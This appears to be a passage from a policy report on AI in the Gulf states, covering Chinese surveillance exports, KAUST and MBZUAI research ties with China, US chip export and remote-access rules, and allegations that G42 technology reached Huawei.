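*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best cross-country evidence on this. The researchers started from Feldstein's sources, used software to search company websites and news reports, and had people check the results. They found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 from China and 215 from the United States. Relative to its sales of other advanced technology, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy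 or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports showed no such pattern.

Feldstein, by contrast, found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of the most closed autocracies. The two results are compatible because democracies are generally richer and buy more technology of every kind, and Beraja and colleagues adjusted for income.

The same study found that when unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, its chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by about 7 percentage points, or by 9 or 10 after further adjustments. There was no similar rise before the unrest, or in purchases from the United States. This suggests that governments turn to Chinese suppliers because they already want more control.

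Elections also tended to become less free in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest. But the estimated decline was about as large in those that bought American systems, although that estimate is less certain. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government's decision to tighten control may explain both the imports and the decline, and they do not conclude that one caused the other. Their data cover announced deals, with prices for only about 5% of them, and they publish no separate estimate for the Gulf.

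Evidence from the Gulf also points to local demand. Dubai's police were seeking Japanese and American recognition software by 2016, Abu Dhabi built Falcon Eye around an American product, and both Saudi Arabia and the UAE used foreign spyware. This fits El Kadi's finding that Chinese cloud firms adapted to Gulf rules.

Chinese suppliers could still increase surveillance by making it cheaper. If a camera costs $1,000 and a Chinese one costs 30% less, $10 million buys about 14,300 cameras instead of 10,000. The saving probably matters less to the Dubai police than to a developer in Ajman or a hotel that has to pay for its own cameras. Three of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, have also withdrawn from parts of the market by adopting policies against some sales. China's tilt towards autocracies predates the first of those policies, in 2018, though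 it was smaller then.

Chinese equipment has therefore probably made Gulf surveillance somewhat more extensive, but the governments would have built most of it anyway. An article in War on the Rocks, an American site on security policy, argues that restrictions on such technology should apply to democratic suppliers as well as to China. Tobias Feakin's *Silicon Sandstorms*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that Gulf owners could also use American AI chips for surveillance. If Riyadh replaced every Hikvision camera and analysed the video on Nvidia processors, China would have fewer ways into the system, but the Saudi government could watch its citizens just as closely.

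## What research and talent do Gulf universities share with China?

Gulf universities share students, staff, laboratories and published research with China. The two most important for AI are King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. About a third of KAUST's postdoctoral researchers and a third of MBZUAI's faculty came from mainland China, according to the latest public figures. KAUST owns 2,800 advanced Nvidia chips, which it received under a US licence. It has restricted who can use them but has kept at least some of its Chinese ties.

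### Chinese researchers and partners

KAUST reported that people from mainland China made up about 20% of its students, 34% of its postdoctoral researchers and 9% of its faculty. China Daily printed the same percentages in an article that mentions a December 2022 ranking, so the figures are probably about four years old. No newer breakdown was found.

Many of KAUST's agreements with Chinese institutions date from the presidency of Tony Chan, who wanted the university to innovate at "Shenzhen speed". On 14 September 2023 the mayor of Shenzhen visited the campus with 50 delegates. KAUST announced that it had signed memoranda on research and talent exchange with several institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (CUHK-Shenzhen).

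Two of that day's agreements were more specific. KAUST and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data (SRIBD) set up a joint laboratory whose research topics include training multilingual language models, according to SRIBD. KAUST and CUHK-Shenzhen also agreed to choose PhD students together for a dual degree, according to CUHK.

MBZUAI's links are less well documented. *Silicon Oasis*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that 25 of the 77 faculty members in the university's staff directory were from mainland China and three were from Taiwan. The count is by origin, so it doesn't separate professors hired from China from those who had spent decades at American universities. ChinaTalk also notes that Lisa Su, the head of the American chip designer AMD, joined the board of trustees, and that Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing-based AI investor, left it.

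These head counts show where people come from, but joint papers would be better evidence of who works with whom. Their totals depend on how analysts count them. *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) has 20 authors, five at KAUST and 15 at SRIBD or CUHK-Shenzhen. Whole counting would credit KAUST with one joint paper. Fractional counting, which divides the credit among the authors, would give KAUST a quarter of a paper and the Shenzhen institutions three quarters. Whole counting shows how often two universities collaborate, but it can hide which one did most of the work.

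Such collaborations can grow out of personal contacts. A 2023 Carnegie Endowment study, cited by the German broadcaster DW, found that links formed at KAUST had led to more cooperation with research organisations in China.

### AceGPT and the 3,000 chips

In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Saudi Arabia had bought at least 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips through KAUST. At about $40,000 each, they would have cost $120 million. They were probably the chips for Shaheen III, the supercomputer KAUST was building, although Data Center Dynamics' *Saudi Arabia acquires 3,000 Nvidia GPUs, UAE buys thousands* listed the two separately. insideHPC's *‘Shaheen III’* (2022) describes an order for 704 computing nodes with four Nvidia Grace Hopper chips each, or 2,816 in total, and every Grace Hopper contains an H100.

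While KAUST waited for them, a team there led by the mathematician Jinchao Xu released AceGPT, an Arabic language model made with SRIBD and CUHK-Shenzhen. The team took two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and trained them further on Arabic and English text. It then fine-tuned them on questions that Arabic speakers had asked online, with answers generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. Finally, it used GPT-4's comparisons of paired answers to train the model to favor those that suited Arab culture.

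The larger AceGPT scored slightly above OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of 80 questions when GPT-4 was the judge. But human judges preferred Turbo's answer 27% of the time and AceGPT's 16% of the time, and called the rest ties.

The AceGPT project worried people at KAUST who were trying to obtain American chips. Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues (2023), in *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*, quoted one person who said many of those involved had warned the university's leaders that its Chinese relationships were "jeopardising the supercomputer". KAUST replied that AceGPT was one professor's research project and had not run on its existing supercomputer, Shaheen II.

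That answer left out the 200 or more Nvidia A100s that KAUST already owned, but AceGPT needed little computing. By the rule of thumb used earlier for humain-m3, the extra training took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, which 200 A100s running at 30% of their top speed could finish in about 30 hours. The staff feared how Washington would see the partnership, regardless of whose chips the team had used.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion*, trained the collaboration's next model, AraLLaMA, on 2,368 of Huawei's Ascend 910A processors. The processors were probably in China, since Huawei has no confirmed Ascend sales in the Gulf. KAUST, the city of Shenzhen and China's national science foundation helped fund the work, which the team did under the joint laboratory. The team also included researchers at three other Saudi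 universities: King Abdulaziz, Prince Sattam bin Abdulaziz and Bisha. Saudi researchers apparently gained access to Chinese computing power, the reverse of what US officials fear.

KAUST expected Shaheen III to be fully working in 2023, but took ownership of the Nvidia chips only in October 2025, under conditions set by BIS, according to TechAfrica News (2025). There is no public evidence that AceGPT caused the delay. A week after the *Financial Times* reported the staff's warnings, BIS announced licence requirements for the whole Gulf, so KAUST would have needed permission even without Chinese partners.

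The university's leaders changed their message on China. According to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*, Edward Byrne, whom KAUST named president in autumn 2024, signalled that it would cut ties with China if they endangered its access to American chips. Some ties continued. KAUST (2025) reports that members of its China alumni chapter visited in February 2025 for talks that included advice to start-ups on entering the Chinese market.

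### Who can use KAUST's computers

KAUST applies different rules to different machines. Its *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) covers Ibex, a smaller cluster, and the part of Shaheen III that uses ordinary processors (CPUs). KAUST's user guide *Shaheen III GPU* covers the part with Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs). The university's *Cloud Request on Orix* (2026) sets the terms for a cluster it is using temporarily through the cloud.

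| Computer | Hardware | Main published limits |
|---|---|---|
| Shaheen III, CPU part | 4,608 nodes of ordinary processors | Outside organisations may apply, including Chinese ones, subject to screening and licence conditions; approved subjects only |
| Ibex | A cluster that includes some GPUs | Outsiders need a committee's approval and screening to use GPUs |
| Shaheen III, GPU part | 2,800 Grace Hopper chips | Restricted access for users travelling in D:5 countries; more than 64 chips per user requires a justification |
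| Orix | 128 H100 and H200 chips | KAUST researchers only; no projects with outside collaborators |

Screening means checking names against the US government's combined list of restricted people and organisations, which includes the Entity List. KAUST was doing some screening before the AceGPT dispute. The version history in earlier rules from KAUST (2024) records a check on organisations in November 2022.

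The October 2024 rules added military work to the existing ban on national security and intelligence work, and let KAUST refuse anyone whose activities support these fields. But they also widened the range of permitted research and let a committee admit organisations on the US Unverified List, which names those whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm.

The travel rule for the Nvidia chips depends on where a user is. It restricts a Saudi professor visiting Shanghai and a student who goes home to Lebanon, which, like China, is in Country Group D:5, but it does not affect a Chinese student in a campus laboratory. BIS keeps the terms of individual licences confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether KAUST's licence also limits use by citizenship. If it does, it could shut out about a third of the university's postdoctoral researchers.

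KAUST has also advertised for an export compliance manager to screen Shaheen III users, review research proposals and keep evidence that the university was meeting its licence conditions. KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure* requires a review before anyone there can buy a powerful GPU. These controls are substantial on paper, but KAUST has not published audit results that would show how well they work.

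### Why universities are a hard case

Export controls work best when a known company uses a known product for a stated purpose. They work less well at a university, because it has hundreds of projects and its researchers move between institutions and publish what they find.

US law covers some of this sharing through the deemed-export rule. If an American engineer shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague in California, the law treats it as an export to China, even though nothing has left the country. Similarly, if a KAUST engineer showed that design to a Chinese colleague in Saudi Arabia, it would count as a re-export to China and might need a licence.

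The University of Utah's *Policies & Compliance* explains that most university activities are exempt from the controls because the information is public or comes from fundamental research, which scientists intend to publish freely. A project can lose this exemption if a sponsor restricts publication or decides which nationalities may take part.

This is why KAUST's *Production Project Proposal Shaheen III CPU* (2025) requires applicants to state whether they have accepted limits on publication or on the nationality of participants. Their answers help KAUST establish whether a project is open enough to be exempt, although the form could look like an attempt to exclude foreigners. The form separately asks for each user's citizenship.

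The deemed-export rule covers the release of technology, meaning information about how to design, make or use a controlled product. This leaves a gap for computing, because someone can train a model on Shaheen III without learning how to make its chips. Controls on that kind of use therefore depend mostly on licence conditions and the newer rules on remote access.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that in May 2026 BIS reaffirmed its headquarters rule for Chinese organisations abroad. The rule only partly fills the gap, because a Chinese citizen on KAUST's payroll works for a Saudi organisation. A visiting professor from CUHK-Shenzhen could do the same research there while still working for a Chinese organisation.

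Shared clusters also make it hard to tell what researchers are using the chips for. A researcher submits a job with a name, a running time and the number of chips needed, and the scheduling software assigns it to free chips. An administrator would have to examine the code and data to learn what a model is for. A researcher could also run a job for a colleague elsewhere and send back the results, which may be why Orix bars projects with outside collaborators "whether formal or informal".

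A single account can provide useful computing power. Each Grace Hopper can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 64 of them running at 30% of top speed would manage:

64 × 990 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

The larger AraLLaMA has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 500 billion tokens, which took roughly 3.9 × 10²² operations. One user could repeat that training in about 24 days, and the Arabic training for humain-m3 in about 85 days. A dishonest user could therefore train a useful specialised model, but would need far more chips to train a frontier model.

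### Military ties and open science

Some Chinese universities, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, do extensive research for the military. These two are on the Entity List, so KAUST's screening should exclude them. Military projects are harder to identify at universities that are not listed. Simulation is a particular concern because similar methods can model the weather, an engine or a missile. The KAUST–SRIBD laboratory works on simulations that combine several kinds of physics, though there is no public evidence that it has done military work.

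Supporters of open science can point out that cutting such ties would keep few results from China. The teams behind AceGPT and AraLLaMA published their methods and released the models, so a laboratory in Beijing could use them without knowing anyone at KAUST. Martin Chorzempa, a China specialist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told DW that whether China benefits from Gulf AI depends on whether it can "access the chips or the models they produce or run". China can already access openly released models, so the chips are the main thing to protect. Collaboration also passes on skills that papers don't record, but 15 of AceGPT's 20 authors were in Shenzhen, so KAUST may have gained as much of this knowledge as it shared.

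Gulf universities also gain from American restrictions on Chinese researchers and students. In 2020 President Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States because they had links to institutions that supported China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military. The ban did not require evidence that they had done anything wrong. A scientist kept out of Stanford could apply to KAUST, but the same links might now worry the officials who license KAUST's chips.

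KAUST would lose many of its staff if Chinese researchers were excluded, and some might continue the same work on Huawei processors, as the AraLLaMA team did. Controls on use are more precise than excluding people by nationality. Orix requires named accounts and logs the activity on each one, so KAUST can investigate a suspicious job without treating every Chinese colleague as a suspect. Orix's ban on outside collaborators is much less precise, because it excludes a co-author at MIT as well as one in Shenzhen.

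## How could chips or computing power in the Gulf reach China?

American computing power in the Gulf could reach China in four ways. Someone could resell the chips or ship them onward, a Chinese company's Gulf subsidiary could buy them, or a Chinese customer could rent them over a network. Software, a trained model or an engineer's knowledge could also go to China while the chips stayed in the Gulf. US law restricts the chips themselves most strictly. It did little to restrict commercial renting until November 2026, and it has no control specifically for trained models.

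| Route | Who must act | Traces | US law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale or transshipment | Someone with access to the hardware, a shipper and a buyer in China | Missing machines, serial numbers, customs and payment records | Needs a licence; BIS presumes denial |
| Purchase by a Chinese company's Gulf subsidiary | The subsidiary and its supplier | Company registers, orders, delivery records | Needs a licence; BIS presumes denial |
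| Remote access | A data centre operator and its customer | Contracts, payments, account and job logs | Needs a licence above a set amount of computing power; mostly open below it |
| Software, model weights or know-how | Anyone who can copy the files or has the skills | Sometimes only a network log | No specific control on weights; some software and technical information needs a licence |

### Resale and transshipment

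A Saudi company that receives Nvidia servers under a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs a separate re-export licence to send them to a buyer in Shenzhen, and BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept that presumption in January 2026, even as it relaxed the policy on some chips exported directly from the United States to China. The UAE companies that can now receive chips without a licence are also restricted, because their permission does not cover resale to customers in China.

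In transshipment, chips pass through the Gulf on their way to China. The paperwork may name a buyer in Dubai even though the people behind the deal intend to send the chips on.

Either way, diverting the hardware leaves evidence, because it has serial numbers, a freight company has to carry it and somebody has to pay for it. If it were taken from a data centre, an inspector could also find it missing. Law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that in May 2025 BIS gave American companies a list of warning signs and recommended checks. Deliberate violations of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and US prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

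### The headquarters rule

A Chinese company might instead ask its subsidiary in Dubai to buy the chips. The headquarters rule, in force since 17 November 2023, requires a licence for this. It applies to controlled chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company operates.

For a year, many exporters were unsure whether the rule still applied. It began as an end-use control in Part 744 of the export regulations, as Crowell & Moring explain, but in January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the provisions covering the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing system. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but did not clearly say what would happen to the older requirement inside it.

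BIS settled the question on 31 May 2026 with guidance telling exporters to keep applying for licences. Mondaq gives the UAE as an example of where a Chinese-owned buyer would need one. In June, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) added that the guidance covers servers and other products containing the chips. But it did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using or servicing equipment they already had. A Chinese-owned data centre that installed Nvidia chips during the year of confusion could apparently keep using them, at least until BIS said otherwise.

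In the Gulf, the rule matters most to Chinese cloud companies. Alibaba would need a licence to put controlled Nvidia chips in its Dubai data centres, and Tencent would need one to do the same in Saudi Arabia. BIS would review both applications with a presumption of denial. Huawei faces the same restrictions in Riyadh and is also on the Entity List.

Joint ventures are harder to classify. A Chinese minority shareholder does not by itself make a Saudi company Chinese, so the exporter has to work out who the ultimate parent is. Another rule would extend the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed organisations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026. The rule was due to return then unless the bureau extended the suspension.

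### Why a Chinese company could rent what it could not buy

Export controls apply to goods, software and technical information. A company in Shanghai that rents an Nvidia chip in Abu Dhabi receives none of these, because the chip stays with its Emirati owner. BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing capacity in this way fell outside its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

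The headquarters rule depends on who receives the chip, so it did not prevent Chinese companies from renting computing power in the Gulf. When an Emirati company bought the chips and Alibaba rented them, the recipient was Emirati. Alibaba could therefore use a processor that a supplier would have needed a licence to ship to Alibaba's own Dubai subsidiary. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* describes Chinese companies lawfully using the same distinction between receiving chips and renting them in Southeast Asia.

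Part 744 already restricted exports according to who will use an item and for what, including uses in weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. In May 2025 BIS warned that selling chips to a cloud provider could require a licence if the seller knew the provider would train AI models for Chinese parties for such purposes. It also warned foreign companies that training a model for a Chinese party that could support these uses might put them on the Entity List "even where no export violation occurs", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report. G42 and Humain have good reason to take this seriously, since a listing could end their supply of American chips. But the warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

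### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap by making the licence for the hardware depend on who will use the data centre. It did not redefine renting as an export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) adds § 744.24 to the export rules. Under this section, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies covered by the headquarters rule.

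Morrison Foerster put the limit at 12 million points of total processing performance, the score that BIS uses to decide whether a chip is controlled. BIS takes the number format that gives a chip its highest score. For Nvidia's GB300 that is the 4-bit format, in which each chip can do about 15,000 trillion operations a second:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000 points per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

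The limit is therefore about 200 GB300s, or slightly less than three full racks. It applies to a single data centre or to several networked to work as one system.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an operator can't avoid the rule by not asking about its customers. The rule also covers chips already in the Gulf. If a Riyadh data centre that has served only Saudi banks starts renting 1,000 GB300s to a Chinese company, the change of use counts as an in-country transfer and needs a licence.

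Operators that were already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS also takes a position on whether some earlier rentals were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls that position "significant but contestable".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what each person sees. ByteDance, whose cloud business is building in Riyadh, could rent a large number of chips to rank TikTok videos without a licence under the rule, but not to train a large language model on the same scale.

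BIS will consider licence applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for a Chinese subsidiary trying to buy the chips. Renting is therefore still easier than owning, but by less than before. A Chinese company needs a licence to own even one controlled chip in the Gulf, but the new rule lets it rent almost 200 of the most advanced ones without a licence. Individual Gulf providers may have to follow stricter terms. Humain, for example, has promised not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its computers, whatever the number of chips.

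The rule also gives Gulf governments a reason to watch their data centres. BIS says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It imposed licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. No Gulf state is on that list, but chips for the Gulf already needed licences unless they were going to approved recipients in the UAE.

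### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting BIS control remote access directly. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It had evidently not become law by late June, when two House members introduced another bill on the same problem. There is no clear sign that the Senate has passed the Act since.

The newer bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said China must not "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The other sponsor, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes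 Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

A law would be harder to undo than a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This or a later administration could withdraw it, much as the Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule.

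### What 3,500 chips could do in 90 days

G42 and Humain each have approval for up to 35,000 GB300s. Suppose one of them rented a tenth of that allotment to a Chinese company for 90 days, and the company kept the chips working at 40% of their top speed of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

3,500 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The speed is right for 8-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises 720 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for a rack of 72 chips, or 10 × 10¹⁵ per chip, but that figure assumes the chips skip zeros, a shortcut ordinary training seldom uses. Without it, the speed is 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. Using 16-bit numbers halves the speed again, which would reduce the total to about 2.7 × 10²⁵. A utilisation of 40% is realistic for a skilled team, since Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model.

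The number of chips is less certain. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a unit that contains two of these processors. If the Commerce Department was counting those units, every total here would double.

Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train that Llama model, released in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in July 2025. The rental would provide enough computing to train a leading open-weight model of 2024, but only about a tenth of the computing used to train Grok 4. If the Chinese company rented the entire allotment for the same 90 days, it could match Grok 4's total, though developers have probably used more for some models since.

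The 3,500 chips would score 210 million points, more than 17 times the limit in the November rule, so the rental would need a licence. A company that stayed just within the limit, with 200 chips, could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. DeepSeek's published figures from December 2024 imply that training its V3 model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The limit therefore rules out training a frontier model but allows training one that was impressive two years ago. It also allows specialised training, such as the Arabic training of humain-m3, which by the earlier estimate would take 200 GB300s about four days.

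It is unclear where MiniMax trained humain-m3. The company announced the model in September 2026, before the remote-access rule existed. If MiniMax rented Humain's chips to train it, the general law probably allowed this, and any violation would have been of Humain's licence conditions or its promise to Washington.

A shipment of 3,500 chips would fill about 49 racks, with 72 chips in each. A rack weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so moving them all would take trucks, warehouses and a specially prepared building in China. A company that rents the chips has to move only the finished model. The files for MiniMax's M3 total about 856 gigabytes and would take roughly 11 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

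But owning the hardware is worth more in the long run. A buyer in China could run the same racks for years, and over four years they could do about 16 times as much computing as in the 90-day rental example. The buyer also wouldn't depend on an operator who might cancel the contract.

### Software, model weights and know-how

A Chinese company that trains a model abroad will usually want to use it in China. Tom's Hardware reports that companies can train offshore on Nvidia chips and then run the finished model in China on Chinese chips. They have to do any further training on private Chinese user data in China, because that data cannot leave the country.

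US law does little to stop the finished model from crossing the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about twice the total in the rental example. BIS never enforced this Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule abolished most of it, including the control on weights.

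The controls on weapons and military intelligence still apply, and certain software and technical information about making chips need a licence. Stealing a company's model is a crime regardless of export law.

Theft of model weights could be harder to notice than theft of chips, because a thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place. One employee or hacker with enough access could do this. The operator might notice an unusually large outgoing transfer, but only if it kept network logs and someone checked them.

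The most valuable thing to steal would be the weights of an American company's closed model, stored in a Gulf data centre to serve nearby customers. The thief would get the result of a training run that might have used hundreds of times as much computing power as a Chinese company can rent without a licence. A downloaded Chinese model, such as Aramco's copy of DeepSeek, carries no comparable risk because its developer already has the weights.

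Know-how is even harder to control. An engineer who has run a large cluster in Abu Dhabi can take that experience to a job in Shenzhen. The deemed-export rule restricts the release of controlled technical information, but not the use of general professional skills. Know-how also moves from China to the Gulf, as the Chinese contribution to AceGPT showed.

### Direct sales to China

Chinese companies have less reason to look for American chips in the Gulf when they can buy them at home. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing license applications for US exports to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a performance score below 21,000 and stay under a separate limit on memory bandwidth. The H200 scores about 15,800, while the GB300 scores 60,000, nearly three times the limit.

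The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips before export, and it limits exports of a product to China to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Exporters must show that the sales will not delay American orders and tell BIS which Chinese companies will use the chips remotely. Introl, a data centre services company, says the sales also carry a 25% tariff.

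The more lenient policy covers only buyers in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a subsidiary elsewhere, so Alibaba has a better chance of receiving H200s in Hangzhou than in Dubai. Washington now allows the sale of some American chips to China itself, even though it says it worries about Chinese companies using them through third countries.

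Documents that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 show that American companies applied to sell over 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers in the six months from December 2025. The buyers included the carmaker BYD and the technology companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. BIS approved the sale of 879,868 chips, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). The Pentagon considered some of the buyers to have links to China's military.

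The approved total of 879,868 chips is more than 12 times the 70,000 the Commerce Department allowed for G42 and Humain in November 2025. The Gulf's chips are much more powerful, but the Chinese approvals still amount to more computing power. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would match about 350,000 GB300s in 16-bit arithmetic. The real figure is probably lower, since the policy also covers weaker chips and an approval does not prove that a delivery took place. Tom's Hardware notes that Beijing has also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, which limits demand from some buyers.

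A company that can buy H200s legally has little reason to smuggle them from the Gulf. It would have to pay a middleman, lose the manufacturer's support and risk prosecution. Companies still have an incentive to smuggle if BIS turns them down or if they want more chips than it will approve.

The sales do much less to reduce the appeal of the Gulf's newest chips. A Chinese developer with a data centre full of H200s may still want GB300s, which are faster and can train a large model with fewer machines. The January policy does not cover the GB300, so the closest legal substitute for buying it is renting it abroad. The November rule restricts such rentals, but only if Gulf operators know which companies are behind their customers and how much computing power they are using.

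## What evidence is there of diversion through the Gulf?

No court is known to have found that anyone moved controlled chips through the Gulf to China. Prosecutors in the main US smuggling cases describe routes through Southeast Asia and have named no Gulf buyer in their public announcements. The most serious allegation about a Gulf company concerns software. People who described US intelligence to the *Financial Times* said that technology from G42 reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. G42 denies this.

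A guilty plea or conviction is the strongest evidence, because a defendant has admitted the facts or a court has tested them. An indictment shows that prosecutors persuaded a grand jury to bring charges, but the defence has not yet answered. Public statements by officials carry some authority, though officials often withhold the evidence behind them. Claims from unnamed sources, including intelligence described to reporters, are harder to check. The weakest evidence is inference from opportunity, which shows only that someone could have diverted chips.

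| Kind of evidence | What there is on the Gulf | Does it concern AI chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty pleas and convictions | None known | – |
| Indictments | None known to name a Gulf buyer | – |
| Public official statements | A congressional committee's 2024 letter on G42's ties to China | Only as a future risk |
| Leaked intelligence | G42 technology reaching Huawei | No, software |
| Unnamed sources | One person who named the UAE as a smuggling route | Yes |
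| Inference from opportunity | Emirati trading networks; Chinese cloud companies in the Gulf | Indirectly |

### The missile allegation

The *Financial Times* published its report on 25 October 2025, citing six people familiar with intelligence that US agencies had gathered in 2022. The missiles were the PL-15 and the PL-17, which Chinese fighter jets carry. Only some of the six vouched for each detail. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* reports that two people said the technology had gone to Huawei and two said it included software to optimise the missiles' flight. A missile can travel farther on the same fuel by following a more efficient path. US officials believed the improvement would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

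G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). US officials disagreed about whether the company had known that its technology would help the Chinese military, but some were alarmed anyway. One former official told the *Financial Times* that the intelligence was "flashing red" and that G42 and the UAE were drifting towards China.

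It is also unclear whether the transfer, if it happened, broke any law. Huawei was already on the Entity List in 2022, so giving it controlled American software without a licence would have been a violation, but software that G42 had written without American technology might have fallen outside US jurisdiction. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee later wrote that G42 had reportedly provided "U.S. technology". But Middle East Eye reports that the UAE may have broken no law, and The Week reports that nobody has made clear what the technology was.

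G42 cannot have been essential to the missiles, though its technology may have improved them. The company was founded only in 2018, and a former CIA specialist on the Chinese military told the *Financial Times* that China had spent the 2010s building and delivering both types, which already outranged their American equivalents.

*New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described G42's involvement as unconfirmed but urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Three weeks later the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia chips for G42. The approval shows only that officials did not consider the allegation disqualifying. They may have thought the intelligence was weak, or believed it and concluded that G42 had since changed.

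The allegation therefore affects how much Washington can trust G42, since a company that once gave Huawei sensitive software might also have given it access to processors, but it is not evidence that any processor left Abu Dhabi.

### The investigations of G42

An investigation by *The New York Times* made much of the American suspicion of G42 public in November 2023. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, US officials feared that the company could become a conduit for advanced American technology to reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had raised the issue with Sheikh Tahnoon. Gordon (2023) reports in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* that the CIA had also written a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and that American officials were pressing G42 to drop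 Huawei.

Two days after the story appeared, Xiao told a conference in Abu Dhabi that he had not finished reading it. He said G42 kept its American partners' data safe, but that once data or models reached a customer, "you don't have that type of control anymore". Anyone who rents out computing power has a similar problem. Within days G42 announced that it would replace its Chinese hardware. Xiao said, "We cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023).

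In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List along with 13 subsidiaries and affiliates. The announcement of his request, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), made three main claims:

- Xiao was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that developed technology with military uses and supported the Chinese armed forces.
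- G42 had relationships with Huawei and with BGI, a Chinese genetics company with subsidiaries on the Entity List.
- Companies and executives linked to G42 had ties to a Chinese scientist who, the committee said, had stolen American military-funded research from the University of California, Los Angeles.

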